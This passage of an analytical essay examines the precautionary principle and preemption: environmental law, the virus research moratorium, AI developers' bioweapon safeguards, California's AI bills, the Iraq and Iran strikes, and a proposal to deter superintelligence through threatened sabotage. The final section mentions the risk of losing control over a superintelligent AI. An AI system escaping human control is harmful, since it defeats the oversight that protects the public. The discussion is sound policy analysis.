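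RAND's Girven makes a different case for the AI exercises. He writes that their goal is "not prediction but preparedness", and that each run adds data on how people reason under deep uncertainty. Green's results make the claim about data plausible. But RAND's note-takers were looking for capabilities and plans that the players wanted. Players without a budget can easily ask for everything, so their requests do not show which capabilities and plans would be worth the cost.

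Organisers could learn more by changing one thing at a time. Smith and colleagues say they may rerun Robot Insurgency with players who can identify the attacker quickly. If those groups handle the crisis better than the earlier ones, that will be some evidence that quick identification is worth having. Organisers could also ask players before and after the exercise how likely they think the disaster is, and treat any rise as a warning, since the exercise has not made the disaster more likely. Dark Winter's designers could have run their epidemic a second time with two infections per case instead of ten. If the players had then contained it, Congress would have heard that the outcome depended on an infection rate that experts disputed.

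## Precaution against a named but unproven danger

A government takes precautions when it restricts an activity that it only suspects of causing serious harm. The players in Dark Winter, by contrast, had to respond to an epidemic that had already begun. Lawyers call the general rule behind such restrictions the precautionary principle, but they disagree on its definition. Scholars have counted at least 19 definitions, according to the OECD. Some allow a regulator to act on a suspicion, while others require a company to prove that its product is safe.

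### From German forests to Wingspread

The precautionary principle grew out of the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight. Bobbert (2025) finds an early form of it in West Germany's first environmental programme, from 1971, and writes that it became the guiding principle of environmental policy partly because air pollution was killing forests.

German officials have a duty to prevent dangers, meaning damage they can foresee with a reasonable degree of probability. *Vorsorge* (precaution) lets them act sooner. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, explains in *Precautionary principle* (2021) that the state needs only plausible or serious indications of a risk. The polluter must then refute those indications. The response has to be proportionate, and can range from collecting information to banning a substance.

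Some of the international texts go further. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), a study of AI and international law, quotes the World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982. Under the non-binding charter, activities "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects.

Governments chose milder wording at the Rio de Janeiro summit in June 1992. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much.

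In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger statement. It appears in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which helped convene the meeting. The participants wanted precautionary measures against any threat to health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. They also wanted the people affected to take part in the decision, and not going ahead to be among the alternatives considered.

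### Harm, evidence and remedy

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel breaks each version of the principle into a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. Under each version, officials should take a specified measure if an activity could cause a specified level of harm and the evidence meets a specified standard. A version is stronger if less harm or less evidence triggers it, or if its remedy is more severe.

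| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from the 1970s | Damage to the environment | Plausible or serious indications | A proportionate response, from research to a ban |
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Potential adverse effects on nature | People do not fully understand the effects | The activity should not proceed |
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty, with no stated minimum | Cost-effective measures |
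| Wingspread statement, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causal links not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |

The knowledge condition causes most of the problems. If it is too demanding, the principle adds nothing to ordinary regulation. The European Environment Agency gives asbestos as an example of a known harm with known probabilities, so banning it today is prevention rather than precaution. If the condition is too lax, almost any activity meets it. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Groundwater Protection in Selected Countries* points out that requiring polluters to show their activities cause no harm demands a "negative" proof, which is impossible.

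A company can, however, meet a stated standard. If none of 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect, the manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident that the side effect occurs in fewer than about one patient in 1,000, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. Shifting the burden of proof therefore works only when the regulator says how much proof is enough.

Severe remedies can also discourage regulators from acting. The American Clean Air Act of 1970 required an "ample margin of safety" for hazardous air pollutants, which could mean allowing no emissions of a substance with no known safe dose. Regulators hesitated to start a process that might close whole industries, and by 1990 they had set standards for only seven pollutants. Congress then listed 189 pollutants and told regulators to require the best controls industry could achieve.

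Supporters of precaution argue that regulators have erred more often by waiting than by acting too soon. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) found that misplaced certainty about the absence of harm had delayed action in most of its case studies. The editors had chosen cases in which harm occurred, so the studies could not show how often early warnings are wrong. In a second volume in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged only four to be clear false alarms. This is evidence against the belief that most warnings prove false, but many of the other cases were still unresolved or concerned warnings on which no regulator had acted.

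### Ewald and the duty to suspect

The French philosopher François Ewald, a historian of insurance, thinks precaution has changed what people can be blamed for. In the early nineteenth century, a French worker who lost a hand in a machine generally had to prove that the employer was at fault. An 1898 law compensated injured workers without that proof, because accidents had become a regular cost of industry that employers could insure against. Both arrangements pay for damage afterwards, which is no help if the damage is irreparable or nobody can calculate it in advance.

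In *The return of Descartes's malicious demon*, Ewald (2002) argues that precaution takes over when a danger is suspected but unproven, and that people then become answerable for what they could only have suspected, as well as for what they knew or should have known. Descartes imagined the demon, a deceiver, in order to doubt everything he believed. A cautious manufacturer must likewise imagine what harm might be hidden in an apparently innocent product. Ewald writes that science is then "consulted less for the knowledge it offers than for the doubt it insinuates".

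The European Court of Human Rights came fairly close to this kind of precaution in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), one of the cases that Druzin and colleagues cite. A gold mine that used cyanide had a large spill in 2000, and a father living nearby said the pollution had made his son's asthma worse. The court did not find that link proven, but it still held that Romania had violated the family's rights because the authorities had failed to assess the risks properly and inform the public.

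Ewald describes a real change, but blaming people for suspicions they ignored is unfair if it depends on hindsight. If a company receives 1,000 vague warnings a year and one turns out to be right, that warning will look damning to investigators, even though the company could have heeded it only by acting on the other 999 too. A duty to investigate serious suspicions is much more reasonable. Romania breached such a duty, and the ruling did not require it to have known what the cyanide would do.

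### Sunstein's objection and two replies

Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance. "Risks are on all sides of social situations," Sunstein writes in *Paralyzing Principle*, so anyone who tries to take precautions against everything must reject every option, including doing nothing. A new heart drug might kill some patients through undetected side effects, but keeping it off the market might kill others it would have saved. If the possibility of deaths is enough to forbid a course of action, the regulator can neither approve the drug nor refuse it.

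Sunstein argues that people still reach decisions in practice because they notice some of the risks and overlook the rest. They apply the principle to a danger that is familiar or frightening, and don't examine the danger the precaution creates. His objection defeats a rule that forbids anything that might do harm, but it is much weaker against the Rio wording, which only stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay.

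Steel replies that the principle should also apply to the precautions it recommends. He requires a precaution to be proportionate, by which he means consistent and efficient. A measure is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also forbid it. Efficiency means that officials should prefer the less costly among consistent measures. If a version forbids both allowing the drug and refusing it, officials have set the harm or knowledge condition too low and must raise it until the principle favours one course.

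A different reply limits the principle to catastrophic harm. Sunstein himself accepts this in *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. For such risks, he wants regulators to achieve a large margin of safety as cheaply as possible. The reasoning is close to maximin under Gardiner's conditions. Limiting the principle in this way avoids paralysis when a precaution sacrifices only money or convenience, because those losses are not catastrophic.

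### A moratorium on dangerous virus research

In October 2014 the American government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or more contagious. It feared that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. Virologists answered that the experiments helped them recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines, so stopping them could also lead to more deaths in a pandemic. The pause affected 21 projects at the National Institutes of Health, which later exempted ten of them. A new system of case-by-case review replaced the pause in December 2017.

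Limiting the precautionary principle to catastrophes does not settle this case, because both options could end in a pandemic. Like maximin, the limited principle gives no guidance when the worst outcomes are equally bad.

Steel's test does better. If a bare possibility satisfies the knowledge condition, the principle forbids both the research and the pause, so officials need a stricter standard, such as a documented route to the harm. Laboratory escapes met that standard, since the SARS virus had infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. The danger of pausing was harder to document, because it depended on one of the halted experiments producing a warning or a vaccine that would otherwise have come too late. Under this standard, the principle supports the pause without also forbidding it. Efficiency then favours a narrow pause, with exemptions for work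 such as breeding animals in which scientists could test treatments for MERS.

A virologist could accept the same standard and argue that the benefits to surveillance were also well documented. The dispute would then be about evidence, which is progress, but requiring consistency does not determine how much evidence to ask for. Officials could still pick the standard that produces the answer they want. They can guard against this by setting the standard before they examine the case.

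### Safeguards against dangers nobody could rule out

An open letter in March 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, but no pause followed. Like the virus moratorium, a pause could have increased the danger it was meant to reduce, in this case by helping less careful developers catch up. The laboratories later adopted a much narrower form of precaution.

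On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required them once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had this ability, but said it could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had for earlier models. In a small trial, people who used Opus 4 to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. The safeguards included filters that checked conversations for dangerous biological content, and tighter security to stop thieves from copying the model.

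OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability was that a system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it treated the system as High capability anyway and switched on the corresponding monitoring and filters.

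"Cannot rule out" is a very weak knowledge condition, and it would be a poor reason to stop developing AI altogether. The companies' decisions are easier to defend because the remedy was mild. The filters covered a narrow range of subjects and left the models usable for nearly everything else, so even a low probability of mass deaths could justify them. Anthropic also said it might relax the measures if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The filters do have drawbacks, such as blocking some legitimate biologists. Each company also wrote its own threshold and judged its own model, so outsiders had limited means of checking whether it had tested earlier models thoroughly enough to justify releasing them without the safeguards.

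By late 2026 the uncertainty was about a higher threshold. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower threshold, for known types of chemical and biological weapon. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic also varied its precautions by user. It made the same underlying model generally available as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong biological safeguards, and let organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity apply for access to Mythos.

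### 153 novices in a laboratory

The developers' tests had mostly measured what a model knew or how well people could plan with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helped people do the physical work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code.

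Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

The trial is good evidence against the fear that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists, since 73 of the 77 people with AI failed. It is only weak evidence against a smaller effect, because so few people in either group succeeded that a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate. It also did not test people with some laboratory training, who might benefit more, or the stronger models that followed.

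A precaution has to be judged on the evidence available at the time. The results appeared nine months after Anthropic's decision and seven months after OpenAI's, so they don't show that the companies were wrong to act. They do strengthen the case for relaxing the safeguards on the models tested, although developers had newer models to assess by then. If a careful trial takes longer than the interval between models, developers will keep having to decide before the evidence arrives. They could shorten the delay by preparing trials in advance and running them on a model before its release.

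### Two Californian bills

California's legislators tried to make some precautions compulsory. Their first attempt, SB 1047, was meant to deal with models that "are not yet known to exist", according to a legislative analysis quoted by Druzin and colleagues. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that the bill would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe, but objected that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a bill based largely on disclosure.

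| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers it covers | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Harm condition | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from specified causes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
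| Knowledge condition | An "unreasonable risk" of such harm bars release | Developers assess "foreseeable and material" risks, but no level of risk bars release |
| Main remedy | Safeguards, the ability to shut a model down, and withholding it if the risk is unreasonable | Published safety plans, reports on new models and serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers |

SB 1047 and SB 53 both used the amount of computation in training to trigger a developer's duties, so the state did not have to prove first that a model was dangerous. Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, since a capable model trained more efficiently could fall below the threshold. SB 1047 would have required a developer to judge whether a model's risk was unreasonable before releasing it, and to withhold the model if it was. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its own safety plan and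 follow it, so evidence of danger prevents a release only if the plan requires it.

SB 53 is therefore among the milder remedies in the German range, which begins with the state collecting information. This addresses part of Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, because incident reports can supply the evidence that a stricter law would need. It also imposes little burden if the danger turns out to be small. But a reporting law offers limited protection if the first serious incident is a catastrophe, which is the case SB 1047's shutdown requirement was meant to address.

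### Whether international law already requires precaution

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI's risk of causing human extinction, so governments are not free to choose between these approaches. In their view, the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law that extends beyond the environment. Because many experts fear serious and irreversible harm from AI, they argue, scientific disagreement cannot excuse inaction. They also argue that the right to life, which human rights treaties protect, gives states a positive duty to act, and that campaigners can test this duty in courts and before monitoring bodies.

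The claim that the principle *permits* action has good support. In disputes over asbestos and hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal body accepted that governments may rely on a respected minority of scientists when they protect health. A country that restricted a risky AI product could make a similar argument if another country challenged the restriction.

It is harder to show that the principle *requires* action on AI. Druzin and colleagues rely on the word "shall" in the Rio Declaration, which is not a binding treaty, and on the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, whose seabed chamber held in 2011 that states sponsoring deep-sea mining must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". But the chamber was interpreting duties that states had already accepted at sea, and it described only a trend towards making precaution part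 of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. Druzin and colleagues report these limits in their notes, along with a scholar's view that in general international law the principle covers only the environment.

One far-reaching proposal would keep every AI product off the market until its developer fully understands its potential adverse effects, including any threat to human existence. This resembles the World Charter for Nature and raises the same problem of proving a negative. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to treat precaution as reversing the burden of proof.

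The case law better supports a more modest duty to investigate risks and share information about them. In 2001 the law of the sea tribunal ordered Ireland and Britain to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear fuel plant, citing "prudence and caution". Romania lost its case because it had not properly assessed a known hazard. A court that extended these rulings to AI could require governments to investigate credible warnings and share what they find, without first deciding how likely extinction is.

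## Preemption of threats that have not yet formed

Preemption deals with a threat that has no definite form yet, such as a weapon nobody has built or a plot nobody has joined. Precaution usually deals with something people are already doing, such as mining gold with cyanide or releasing an AI model. International lawyers use "preemption" more narrowly. For them, a preemptive attack hits an enemy who is about to strike, and a preventive attack hits one who might become dangerous later. What geographers and security scholars call preemption is mostly what lawyers call prevention, which the law treats much more strictly than a strike on an enemy about to attack.

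### From the *Caroline* to the 2002 strategy

On the night of 29 December 1837, Canadian militiamen crossed into the United States, drove the crew off a steamboat called the *Caroline*, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. American sympathisers had been using the boat to supply rebels against British rule in Canada. Britain called the raid self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, answered that Britain had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means", with no time to deliberate, and that its forces had done nothing excessive. Lawyers still use this standard, known as the Caroline test. Scholars disagree about whether the raid met it, according to *The Merits of the Case*, a history of the dispute.

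An army massing on a border can pass the test for preemption, but a reactor that might yield a bomb in several years fails it, because the threatened country still has time to negotiate, send inspectors or build defences. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) quotes the American position at the time, that a country's capacity to injure or even destroy another does not by itself justify an attack on it.

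President George W. Bush's administration set out a looser standard of imminence in *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of its National Security Strategy of September 2002. It accepted that lawyers had usually looked for a visible mobilisation of forces, but argued that terrorists and "rogue states" could hide their weapons and use them without warning. It therefore proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" and to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

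This wording allows for doubt about when and where an attack will come, but not about whether one will come. A government that knows an enemy has decided to attack, even without knowing the date, has much stronger evidence of a threat than one that fears a hostile state might one day build a weapon. The administration set no separate standard for the weaker case. It promised better intelligence and warned other nations not to use preemption as a pretext for aggression, but it did not explain how much evidence a preemptive attack would require.

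### Cheney's one percent

The journalist Ron Suskind described an even looser standard in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001, CIA officials told Vice President Dick Cheney of fears that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda obtain a nuclear weapon. According to Suskind, Cheney answered that if there was a 1 per cent chance of this, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". He added that the question was about the response, not the analysis.

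Cheney's rule treats a threat with a 1 per cent chance as certain, which overstates the expected loss a hundredfold. As in the smallpox alarm, further evidence about likelihood becomes irrelevant once a threat passes the threshold. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 per cent chance of an unprecedented plot from a 0.1 per cent chance, so in practice officials judge whether a plot is plausible rather than how probable it is, and the rule prescribes the same response to every plot they find plausible.

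The doctrine looks less reckless in its original setting. The CIA's director flew to Pakistan to press its president, and Pakistani officials questioned the scientists. A 1 per cent chance of nuclear terrorism easily justifies those steps. But officials who treat a threat as certain can justify an invasion by the same reasoning, and the doctrine has no test for when a response is out of proportion to the evidence.

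### The case against Iraq

PBS's *White House Sends National Security Strategy to Congress* (2002) noted that the strategy's doctrine would support the administration's campaign for possible military action against Saddam Hussein. Officials made four main claims about Iraq before the March 2003 invasion. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported on the first three in 2004.

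| What officials claimed | Main evidence | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had stocks of chemical and biological weapons | Weapons that Iraq had failed to account for since 1991, satellite pictures, informants | No stockpiles, only old leftover munitions. Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 |
| Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories | Chiefly one defector, code-named Curveball | No such laboratories. Curveball later admitted inventing the story |
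| Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme | Imported aluminium tubes, a reported attempt to buy uranium from Niger | The programme had ended in 1991. The tubes were for ordinary rockets, and documents about Niger were forgeries |
| Iraq might give its weapons to al-Qaeda | Past contacts, and the word of a prisoner who later withdrew it | The 9/11 Commission found contacts but no working relationship |

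Iraq was only partly a case of acting on a possibility. Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Saddam had weapons of mass destruction, and most American intelligence agencies were also confident that he did. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons. Such bad intelligence would have misled even an official who weighed probabilities carefully. But analysts in the energy and state departments had disputed parts of the nuclear case, and officials presented the evidence to the public as much firmer than it was.

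Reasoning from possibilities mattered most when new evidence arrived. Bush had said in October 2002 that the country could not wait for final proof, because it might come as a mushroom cloud. From late November, United Nations inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles. An official who had thought there was a 70 per cent chance that Iraq had them, and an 80 per cent chance that the inspectors would find them if so, should then have lowered the first estimate to about 32 per cent. If the official thought Iraq hid things so well that the inspectors had only a 20 per cent chance, the estimate should have fallen to about 65 per cent.

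It was unclear how much the weapons inspections in Iraq showed, and a few more months of them would have helped to settle the question. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, asked for months more on 7 March 2003, but the invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Body Count project has counted well over 100,000 civilians killed in the war and the violence that followed.

Just Security points out that the administration based its legal case on Iraq's alleged breach of a Security Council ceasefire resolution, not on preemption. The administration used preemption in its political argument, where the doctrine made the remaining doubts sound like reasons to act quickly.

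### Massumi's argument

The best-known critical account of this reasoning, the philosopher Brian Massumi's 2007 article *Potential Politics and the Primacy of Preemption*, contrasts preemption with prevention and deterrence. Prevention assumes that officials can identify the causes of a danger and remove them. Deterrence assumes an enemy who already has a weapon and can be frightened out of using it. Preemption starts from a threat that remains uncertain however much officials research it, because the enemy may not yet exist or may not have decided what to do.

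Massumi argues that anyone who cannot wait for a threat to form has to draw it out, and that preemption therefore helps produce the enemies it is directed against. His main example is Iraq, where the invasion attracted jihadist fighters and Bush then described the country as a central front in the war on terror.

He also argues that events cannot refute preemption, because its supporters can take an attack as proof that the danger was real, and the absence of one as a sign that the policy worked or that the danger is still hidden. When the weapons did not turn up, defenders of the war could still say that Saddam could have had them, and that if he could have, he would have.

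The logical part of this argument is correct. As with the computer fears of 2000, a year without attacks cannot by itself show whether a policy prevented them or nobody was planning any. It therefore does not justify either officials' claims of credit or critics' claims that the danger was imaginary.

Evidence can still count against a preemptive policy. The claim that Iraq had stockpiles was specific, and a search refuted it. The vaguer claim that Saddam hoped to rearm once sanctions ended was not refuted, and the Iraq Survey Group found some evidence for it. Massumi accurately describes how advocates can retreat from a specific claim to a vague one, but other people can notice the retreat and refuse to accept the vague claim as a reason for war.

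Preemption has produced new threats in some cases but apparently not in others. American intelligence agencies judged in 2006 that the war in Iraq had become a rallying cause for jihadists, and the group that later called itself Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in occupied Iraq. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in 2011 that the Osirak raid had pushed Saddam into a more determined, secret nuclear weapons programme. By contrast, Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, and there is no public evidence that Syria built another. Defenders of the strike add that Islamic State later captured the area where the reactor had stood.

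Officials can make a preemptive policy easier to test by writing down beforehand what they expect to find, how they expect the enemy to respond, and by when. Several kinds of evidence would then count against it:

- a thorough search that finds nothing
- captured records that show no plan to attack
- a larger and better hidden weapons programme after a strike than before
- similar countries that dropped their programmes without an attack, as Sweden and South Korea did

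In 2004 the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed that a state wanting to use preventive force should first present its evidence to an international body and afterwards accept an impartial inquiry, with penalties if its claims proved false. Powerful states would be unlikely to join such a system, but a national legislature could demand much the same from its own government.

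### Precaution against terrorists

In *Governing Terrorism Through Risk* (2007), Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster drew on François Ewald's work on suspicion to argue instead that the war on terror followed the logic of precaution. In their view, officials treated terrorism as a serious and irreversible harm, planned for the worst case, aimed for zero risk, and shifted the burden of proof to the suspect.

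In November 2002 the Security Council required Iraq to give a full account of its weapons programmes, and American officials treated the gaps in that account as signs of guilt. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in secret and kept poor records, so it could not prove that they were gone, a difficulty shared by a company that must prove its product can never do harm.

Massumi's account better describes what the war did. A moratorium only stops an activity, but the invasion replaced a government and created new dangers. The two accounts are compatible if precaution explains how officials handled their doubts and preemption explains how they intervened. Calling the war precautionary doesn't excuse it, because under Daniel Steel's consistency requirement, a rule that forbids tolerating a possible catastrophe in Iraq could not recommend an invasion that might cause another.

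Some scholars think preemption also removes legal limits on what a state may do to individuals. E-IR's *Catastrophic Futures, Precarious Presents & Temporal Politics of (In)security* argues that officials who act on an imagined future supply their own evidence, and that suspects cannot prove their innocence of something they have not yet done. One of its examples is Mohamed Hersi, a Canadian whom police arrested at Toronto airport in 2011 because they believed he was going to join the militant group al-Shabaab in Somalia. Police admitted that he was not a direct threat to Canadians at the time. But a court tried and convicted him, and conspiracy laws have long punished people for preparing a crime. The case is therefore much clearer evidence of early state intervention than of the removal of legal limits.

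### Freezing money before a plot exists

Governments have used preemption more routinely against terrorist financing. In *Speculative Security* (2012), Marieke de Goede studied how they pursued it after 2001. The September 2001 plot cost al-Qaeda about $400,000 to $500,000, and the London bombings of 2005 cost less than £8,000. Because attacks are cheap, the payments behind them can look like ordinary spending, so investigators examine whom people know, which charities they support and how they send money abroad. De Goede argues that authorities can then freeze money because it might one day pay for violence, even though nobody has planned an attack.

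In November 2001 the American government closed the offices of al-Barakaat, a company that many Somalis used to send money to their families. Staff of the 9/11 Commission later reported that the FBI could not substantiate the company's alleged links to terrorism. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent eleven years on a United Nations sanctions list without a conviction. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that the European Union had frozen his assets without giving him a fair chance to answer the case against him.

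An asset freeze is easier to defend than a war because officials can return the money, and slowing the flow of funds may stop plots that never become public. But officials call freezes preventive rather than punitive, so they do not have to meet the criminal standard of proof, and the owner cannot prove that the money would never have funded an attack. A freeze that expired after a year unless officials produced new evidence would keep most of the benefit and return the burden of proof to officials.

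Kadi's case also shows that preemption changes when officials try to carry it out. De Goede, Simon and Hoijtink (2014) argue in *Performing preemption* that the grand language of preparing for the worst meets obstacles in existing bureaucracies, and that these obstacles shape what preemption becomes. Courts, for example, made European officials give reasons for listing people. Critics who rely mainly on speeches and strategies can easily miss these changes.

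### The cost of waiting for imminence

Defenders of early action reply that the Caroline test, which arose from an attack on a steamboat, is poorly suited to nuclear weapons. Once a hostile state has a bomb in a deep bunker, it may be too late to remove it by force, so the last chance to act can come years before an attack is imminent. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of law and cyber operations, in which a majority of the experts preferred a "last feasible window of opportunity" standard to a strict test of how soon the attack will come. Under that standard, a state may act if waiting would leave it unable to defend itself when the attack begins.

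This is a serious objection to measuring imminence by the calendar alone, but the window test still requires that an attack is coming. Without that condition, a government could strike any rival whose defences were improving. The Obama administration's 2016 version listed the probability of an attack as one of several factors, along with its likely scale and the chance of better opportunities later. *Three independent justifications* argues that the catastrophic scale of a nuclear attack supports calling the Iranian threat imminent, but the scale of an attack does not show how near or likely it is.

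People can also check past claims that time to stop a threat was running out. In 1992, Benjamin Netanyahu warned that Iran could be three to five years from a nuclear weapon. Defenders of such claims can answer that sabotage, sanctions and the 2015 nuclear agreement slowed Iran down, which is partly true. But this also means that governments had ways to gain time without a war.

### Iran from June 2025

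On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran and told the Security Council that it was acting against an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The Jerusalem Post reported that Israel's deputy attorney-general, Gilad Noam, spoke of "the last window of opportunity". On 22 June the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The US Mission to the United Nations claimed collective self-defence, meaning the defence of Israel, in its *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025).

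The evidence of Iran's capability was much better than the evidence of Iraq's had been. Iran had about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and within days could have enriched it to the 90 per cent used in weapons. Its leaders had also repeatedly threatened Israel. But in March 2025 American intelligence had judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

Under international law, a state's capability to attack is not enough to justify striking it first. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* says the first question is whether the expected action would count as an armed attack. A nuclear strike plainly would, so the dispute was over whether one was coming. The Times of Israel's *Do Tehran’s nuclear program and terror proxies legally justify Israel’s attack* reports that the legal scholar Marko Milanovic thought Israel had not shown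 that Iran had the capability and the intent to attack, or that Israel had no later chance to stop it. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) also judged the strikes unlawful.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and began a war that had not ended by early December. President Trump had said that the first American strikes "obliterated" the nuclear sites. Shortly before the new attack, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran was not enriching uranium but was trying to reach the point where it could. The American government argued in a letter of 10 March that a judgement of imminence must take account of Iran's conduct over decades. Just Security replied that events since 1979, however terrible, did not create a right to attack in 2026.

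Defenders then relied more on an argument that does not require an imminent attack. An April State Department statement, which appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), described the campaign as the latest round of an ongoing armed conflict. JINSA's *You Bet This Is A War of Choice. Just Not America’s* finds this more compelling than the argument from imminence, since a country already at war need not justify each new attack separately. A later article in Just Security called the claim "a true red herring", and another reported a broad consensus among international lawyers that the operation went beyond self-defence. The argument is also weak as a guide to policy, because if a conflict has lasted since 1979, a government never has to show that an attack is coming. Evidence about the threat then stops mattering, much as it does under Cheney's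 rule.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025 (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Outsiders had measured Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium before the strikes, but now they can only guess where it is. Someone who reasons from the worst possible case will see the missing uranium as grounds for striking again, which is close to the cycle that Massumi described. Unlike the threats he had in mind, though, this is one that inspectors could check. Finding the uranium buried and untouched would support the claim that the strikes set Iran back, while finding that Iran had moved it to a secret plant would count heavily against that claim.

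### Threatening sabotage to deter superintelligence

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang applied similar reasoning to artificial intelligence in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They warn that a state with the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could dominate every other state or lose control of the system. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds. If every government knows this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

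The proposal differs from the war in Iraq in an important way, because it is meant to make sabotage unnecessary. A state that knows the limit can stay below it. Under the proposal, states would also make their intentions clear, agree on steps to keep a crisis from escalating, and allow more transparency about large AI projects.

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr soon questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which nobody could overlook, but the new proposal would require it to act before the dangerous system existed, based on its own judgment of what a rival was doing. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem. Governments might mistake an ordinary project for a bid for superintelligence, or miss a real one, especially if it depended on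 better algorithms rather than larger data centres.

Even good monitoring could produce many mistakes. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid, and intelligence agencies flag 90 per cent of real bids but also 10 per cent of ordinary projects. Only about a third of flagged projects will then be real bids. A threat based on such signals might also drive projects into hiding, as the Osirak raid did with Iraq's nuclear programme.

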